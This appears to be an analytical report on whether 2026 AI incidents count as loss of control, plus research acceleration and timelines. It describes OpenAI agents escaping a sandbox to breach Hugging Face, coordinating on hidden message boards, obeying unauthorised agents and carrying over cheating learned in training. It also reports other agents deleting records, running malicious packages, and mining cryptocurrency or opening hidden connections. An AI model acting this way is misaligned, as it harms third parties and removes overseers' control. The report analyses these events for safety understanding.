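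### Whether a preventable failure can be a loss of control

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. His main example was the attack on OpenAI's network, in which he said the company had lost control of "a big chunk" of its computing infrastructure. OpenAI has confirmed that agents gained full administrator access to one research cluster. Russell is therefore right about the kind of event, but outsiders can't check his description of its size because the cluster's share of the company's computing is not public.

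LeCun thinks the incidents were entirely preventable and called the sandboxes "horribly designed" (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He has a strong case about July, because OpenAI later found that software for monitoring its models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company already had this software but was not running it on the test.

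His claim that the agents did exactly what people had asked is less convincing. OpenAI had asked each agent to exploit a particular weakness in a particular program, and that task did not include attacking another company. Some of the agents recognised this in their reasoning.

Other critics object to the idea that the agents rebelled. Techdirt says the word "rogue" unhelpfully treats software as human. An essay in Breakthrough Journal, whose two authors say they have no special expertise in AI, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It argues that training had rewarded undetected cheating, and that the agents then applied what they had learned to impossible tasks, with huge computing budgets and a poorly secured sandbox. OpenAI's findings support much of this explanation, since attempts at complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs that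 produced the research model.

None of this conflicts with Russell's description, because people can lose control of a system that has no will, as they did with the Morris worm. A failure can also be both preventable and a loss of control. The security expert Bruce Schneier told the Daily Caller News Foundation that an owner whose dog bites someone can't excuse the bite by saying the dog went rogue. The owner is to blame because the dog should have been under control and was not.

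*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) offers a way to combine the two explanations. Its framework, borrowed from industries where accidents can be deadly, traces an incident through a chain of causes, from an organisation's habits to a single error by the agent. OpenAI took a similar view of its own case, concluding that it was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

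The critics and Russell disagree about what to do next. If the sandbox was the main problem, companies can solve it with better engineering. But if the models learned in training to get around obstacles, they will probably look for the next gap too, and each new sandbox will have to contain a more capable model.

### How weak the systems were

The incidents are relevant to the labour-only case only if the systems involved had less-than-human general capability. Each system was at least as good as people at some things. The research model behind the July attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and was good enough at hacking to find weaknesses that nobody had known about. Wijk and colleagues say its agents achieved things together that none could have managed alone.

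But their judgement was poor. They worked for days to defeat a check that did not exist, got in one another's way, and accepted orders from agents with no authority to give them. A junior employee stuck on a test would probably ask for help or give up long before breaking into another company.

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) argues that the agents attacked Hugging Face because they did not have enough general intelligence. Archer and Suhendra think a truly general intelligence would notice when its instructions had stopped making sense and would question them, as people do, whereas language models only continue a "plot" that someone else has started.

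If Archer and Suhendra are right, being below human level is not a protection and may even add to the danger, since these agents were skilled enough to break into a company but lacked the sense to see that they shouldn't. The agents that refused to take part are a problem for this theory, because they seem to have done the kind of questioning it rules out. Archer and Suhendra could answer that a refusal is another familiar plot, but they could explain any behaviour that way, which would make the theory hard to test.

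| Incident | Where the system fell short | Could people stop it? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Knowing when to give up and whose permission counted | Yes, but OpenAI noticed eight days after the attack began | Some data and code copied, and parts of two companies' systems compromised |
| Anthropic's four cases | In one case, telling a real business from a fictional one | Probably, if staff had noticed the internet connection | Personal data read, records deleted, malicious package run on 15 systems |
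| UK AI Security Institute | Staying within the limits of the test | An alert gave staff the chance | Real people received deceptive messages and harmful files |
| Email scripts at OpenAI | Acting sensibly after a loss of context | Nobody needed to, because the agent never ran them | None |
| Grok Bot at NewCore | Following a repeated instruction | Not by telling it to stop | No employee data obtained |

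The July attack was a loss of control in the broad sense. OpenAI's agents ignored the limits of their task and escaped the sandbox, so for about eleven days the company was neither directing nor constraining them. OpenAI could still stop them, and it took its first containment measures within about a day of the alert on 19 July. The attack therefore falls well short of the severe sense used by Bengio and colleagues. The email scripts were only a warning sign, because the agent took no harmful action.

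The harm in July was limited mainly because the agents were pursuing a high test score and had no use for most of what they could reach. OpenAI's containment did little to limit it. Agents with the same access and a goal that required destroying data could have done far more damage in the eight days before anyone at OpenAI noticed.

### Why the cases say less about weaker systems

OpenAI had deliberately removed protections that its customers' agents have. In later tests, the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT made its models more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around them. If that reduction had applied evenly in July, about 7 agents would have joined the attack instead of 700. Seven agents might still have been enough for a smaller attack, since a single agent started the message board and others then found it.

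Breakthrough Journal argues more broadly that every well-known incident involved models in settings designed to test their limits. But the Muse and Grok Bot cases happened while people were using the agents for ordinary tasks. They were much less serious, which suggests that normal safeguards make a difference.

A bigger limitation of the July attack as evidence is that the agents were highly skilled at hacking. The attack supports the argument that a system can escape control with only some human abilities if it is excellent at the ones it needs, but it provides little evidence about a system that is mediocre at everything.

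Researchers at Texas A&M University studied more ordinary failures by rebuilding 108 reported accidents involving AI agents in isolated test environments, according to HeadTopics' *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金……AIエージェントの“やらかし”108件の再現性をテスト*. In 62 of the accidents, nobody was attacking the system. The agent missed a hazard in its environment, such as a test that shared a database with the live system, or a payment in the wrong units. Each of five leading models repeated at most about 30 per cent of the accidents. The researchers reproduced the original damage in 96 cases by also trying older or weaker models and adjusting some of the tests.

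These results show that agents can do damage because they are weak, even without any skill at hacking. The two most common causes were acting on the wrong target and taking drastic steps without confirmation or a limit. Repeating the rules in the agent's instructions prevented only a minority of the damage. Most such accidents are not a loss of control, because the owner can switch the agent off once someone notices the mistake. They become one only if the agent continues unnoticed, or if so much depends on it that nobody dares to stop it.

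An earlier case comes closer to loss of control. In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, reported that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency and open hidden network connections without authorisation, according to Hindustan Times. ROME was probably well behind the leading systems of late 2026, so an agent does not seem to need extreme ability to start acting outside its task. It is much harder for an agent to succeed at this when people are paying attention.

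### Whether containment is improving

Operators can stop a system that worries them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff suspended access to a model built for long tasks after they saw failures during limited internal use that earlier tests had missed. The company restored limited access after adding new tests, closer monitoring and more control for users. It published this account on 20 July, the same day that it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Unlike in the attack, people were watching the model during its internal use.

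OpenAI has since required monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Under that rule, the staff who responded to the alert on 27 June might well have paused the test. OpenAI has also given four outside organisations access to its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, although it can study only models and training periods agreed in advance.

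These measures work only if someone notices a problem. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that AI developers responded to the summer's incidents by locking systems down, while their ability to detect a loss of control still lags behind what the systems can do. The July attack supports this argument, since agents had been using hidden message boards for two months before the people in charge understood what the boards were.

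The assumption that operators contain AI competently was therefore false in 2026, at least in research and testing. Because it failed at OpenAI, Anthropic and a government institute that specialises in AI security, it is hard to rely on elsewhere. An ordinary company would usually run a less dangerous model with more safeguards, but would also have fewer people who could tell when something had gone wrong.

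### How expert assessments changed

Experts became more concerned about loss of control between 2024 and 2026. In 2024, an interim version of the report led by Bengio found "no significant loss of control risk" from the AI systems of the time. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues saw early signs of the relevant capabilities, though not enough for a severe loss of control. In July, the United Nations panel warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities, and that it might be too late to act by the time evidence of a danger was clear.

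The wording exaggerates the change a little, because the first two statements are about what AI systems could do and the third is about whether people are ready for it. An expert could consistently believe both that no current system can permanently escape human control and that safeguards are falling behind.

The United Nations panel published its warning a week before the agents set up their message board, so the attack on Hugging Face did not cause the shift. The attack did affect what people closer to the events said. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and accepted that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, agreed in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that it was a major warning shot and added that it "might be the last one we get". The panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027.

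## Whether systems stay below human level

Finally, the labour-only case assumes that AI systems will stay below human level and won't speed up the development of stronger ones. These are separate claims. AI could greatly speed up software research while remaining worse than people at many other things for decades. It could also reach human level within a few years through human research, with little help from earlier systems.

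The second claim matters even if today's AI is harmless. If weak systems help build strong ones, people will have less time to prepare than they would expect from the weaknesses of current systems.

### What partial automation can achieve

AI already does part of the work of AI research. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, shows how far this can speed up the whole:

speed-up = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

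Here *f* is the share of the work that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster it gets. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. Those 80 days shrink to 8 but the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 days and the speed-up is about 3.6. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could not exceed 5.

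This is a good reason to doubt that AI with gaps in its research skills could cause explosive progress. Anthropic has already run into this problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the company's code.

But the formula assumes people keep doing the project the same way. Suppose they spend the 20 slow days choosing which experiments to run. Once experiments are quick, they could spend only 5 days choosing and run twice as many experiments, which would take 16 days. The project would then take 21 days, a speed-up of about 4.8. Automation can also create new work. If people kept to the original plan but needed 10 extra days to check the AI's work, the project would take 38 days and the speed-up would fall to 2.6.

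The share of the work that AI can do also changes. If a better model raised it from 80 to 95 per cent, the maximum speed-up would rise from fivefold to twentyfold. AI below human level could therefore help researchers build the model that removes the next bottleneck.

### Whether progress could feed on itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same. The paper's answer depends on how strongly research effort improves algorithms, how strongly better algorithms improve AI, and how strongly better AI adds to research effort. If the product of these three quantities is greater than 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

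They put the first at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They put the second at about 6.5, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. The third then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra ECI point would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

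Their rough estimate of the actual productivity gain is 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At 15 per cent a point, the staff would have become about nine times as productive.

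Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain may be even further below the threshold. But they think the gain per point is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

A shortage of chips could slow research even if skilled researchers were plentiful, because new ideas need testing on chips. Epoch AI estimates that experiments took up about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A million AI systems doing research would have to share the available chips. Some improvements also have a limit. Software that uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency can become at most twice as efficient, so AI that was good only at this kind of work would produce a short spurt of progress.

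The acceleration might also be narrow. AI improves most easily at tasks where a computer can check the result, such as programming and mathematics, so it might help build systems that program better and better but still can't manage a long, messy project. Such systems could stay below human level in general capability for many years while becoming far better than people at hacking. If seizing control takes only some human abilities, their remaining weaknesses would offer little protection.

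### How much AI contributes to AI research

Anthropic has begun to measure how much of its research and development Claude does. Its index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at that level rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

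Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. The company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index also doesn't measure how fast research is progressing. If Claude leads the easiest quarter of the work, research may hardly speed up.

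OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the company's figures show how much work it gives to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace.

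The best evidence on how fast AI is improving comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration.

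Earlier figures in Anthropic's documents had not established a doubling. The acceleration was at least 1.5 times in one case and about 1.7 times in another, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The higher estimate depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Someone who looked only at its public models could still reasonably conclude that progress made one large jump in the spring and otherwise continued at the old rate.

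Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion either. According to a German version of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

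Staff who used Anthropic's strongest internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that figure and the 1.9 were both right, Amdahl's law would imply that only about 52 per cent of the work had become faster. The comparison is rough because the 1.9 covers a whole year in which staff mostly used weaker models, and because people are poor judges of their own productivity. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and question framing.

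The same review said that Anthropic's risk assessment had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. The November findings support that criticism. Most of the acceleration came from people using AI as an assistant, so AI apparently doesn't have to match a human researcher to speed up the development of stronger systems.

### Where AI researchers still fall short

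AI has become very good at reproducing published research. On a benchmark where systems must reproduce a paper's results using its code and data, success rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether an agent could do original research, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing power for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

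The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas similar to the authors' own, but dismissed them after tests on small datasets the agents had made up or picked by hand. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They also sought comments from AI reviewers, who never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats when they needed to redesign the research, and they finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

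A second test on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, produced nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a small sample. The authors also knew that AI had written what they were grading, and they may have favoured their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that change will be slow, were among the researchers. The models tested were older than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in September.

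The study is good evidence that AI could not take over research projects in mid-2026. It provides much less evidence about whether AI could speed them up, because a researcher who makes the difficult decisions can still leave days of engineering to an agent.

### When AI might reach human level

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than 20 years, partly because they concern different things. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) about AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives an 80 per cent chance that such AI will exist by 2100. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has separate questions on a "weakly general" system and a fully general one, which is harder partly because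 it includes a robotics task, assembling a model car. Cunningham and colleagues quote a prediction that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made in May about AI that could build its own successor.

| Forecaster | What AI must be able to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens this century |
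| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it happens this century |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass a set of tests for "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass harder tests, including a robotics task | October 2032 |
| Jack Clark | Build its own successor without people | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |

Although the experts' date is 2050, their figures imply only about a 40 per cent chance that such AI will arrive by then, because they also give a one-in-five chance that it won't arrive this century. But their standard is very high, and a system could stop being clearly worse than ordinary people long before it beat nine out of ten professionals in every office job. The institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest the typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

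The AI Futures Project relies more on trends. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that METR's time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, seven doublings would take the horizon from the 16 hours METR measured in March to about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of human work, in the second half of 2028. This extrapolation assumes the trend continues far beyond the longest tasks METR can measure. It also uses a 50 per cent success rate, and a system that failed half its year-long projects would be a poor replacement for most employees.

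Trends can also end. Anthropic describes one future in which shortages of energy or chips slow progress, but considers this unlikely because it sees no levelling off so far (The Decoder, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*).

The forecasts disagree too much to show when AI will reach human level, but they are still a problem for the labour-only case, which holds only if AI stays weaker than people for as long as governments rely on it. On some of these forecasts, AI would reach human level before a retraining programme that takes ten years to build was ready.

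### Whether early failures make people safer

Weak AI might have the advantage of failing while the damage is still small. People might then take the danger seriously and deal with it before stronger systems arrive. The incidents of 2026 could turn out to be such warnings.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, follow a similar thought to an uncomfortable conclusion. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher and falls further. They argue that safety measures could do the same for AI:

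1. AI will eventually have a serious safety failure, which they define as one directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people shouldn't make AI safer. The three philosophers offer this as a puzzle and invite readers to say which premise is wrong.

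Optimists would reject the first premise, because safety might improve faster than AI becomes dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety measures always depend on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety is much harder than destruction. Even if AI improved safety as quickly as it increased the danger, safety would sometimes fall behind, and later lapses would do more damage.

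Another response is to limit the damage from a failure instead of preventing it. The philosophers doubt this would be reliable enough, but they accept that some measures both help prevent failure and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher and give her something to grab as she fell. Strict limits on what an AI agent can access might work the same way.

The second premise has a more serious problem, because the first failure may not be the last. Suppose that without a safety measure AI causes 10,000 deaths in 2028, and that with it the first failure comes in 2033 and causes a million. If developers carry on after the 2028 disaster and the 2033 one happens anyway, leaving out the measure adds 10,000 deaths. Comparing only the first failures would then wrongly suggest that leaving it out saves 990,000 lives.

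The result then depends on what people learn from the first disaster. If the second disaster, in 2033, is otherwise certain, the first saves lives overall as long as it makes the second more than 1 percentage point less likely, which is a low bar. But if the safety measure had a 20 per cent chance of preventing the second disaster, the first would be the better option only if it made the second more than 21 percentage points less likely. The argument is therefore strong only if safety measures do almost nothing except delay the disaster, and there is little reason to believe that this is true of all of them.

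Cappelen and colleagues doubt that learning changes much, because people can apply lessons only so quickly and the same reasoning applies again to each new system. They also suggest that a climber may learn more from a bad fall than from a harmless one. If the same is true of AI, small accidents may be too mild to change anyone's behaviour.

Developers can learn from an early failure only if someone notices it. Anthropic's monitoring flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most urgent. Investigators also have to find the cause of the failure, and stronger systems have to share that cause. Developers get no warning about deception from an agent too weak to deceive anyone. They can also learn the wrong lesson, for example if they train a model until it passes a test that it has only learned to recognise.

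Developers also need time to learn from the failures of weak systems before stronger ones are built. If weak systems speed up AI research, they shorten that time. With AI progress at 1.9 times its earlier pace, a safety fix that took a year to develop would be ready only after nearly two years' worth of progress at the old rate.

### Signs of a short or long below-human stage

AI companies could measure how much each new model speeds up their research by giving half of their research teams the latest model and the other half one that scored ten ECI points lower. Each team would get the same number of chips. If the teams with the latest model got about 2.4 times as much done in three months, the gain would match the current estimate of 9 per cent per ECI point. If they got four times as much done, the gain would reach the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

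Faster research alone would not show that AI was approaching human level in general, because the gains might be confined to programming and mathematics. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models and more papers. If authors then accepted a large share of the agents' work, AI would have overcome a weakness in judgement that more engineering skill doesn't fix. Rapid improvement in long office projects and household robotics would also suggest that AI won't stay below human level for long.

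Signs of a long stage below human level would include repeated rejections of the agents' papers despite much higher benchmark scores, and slower progress once companies could no longer add chips as quickly. Another sign would be the share of Anthropic's research at AL5 staying at zero while the share at AL4 approached 100 per cent, which would mean people were still necessary after AI had taken over most of the work.
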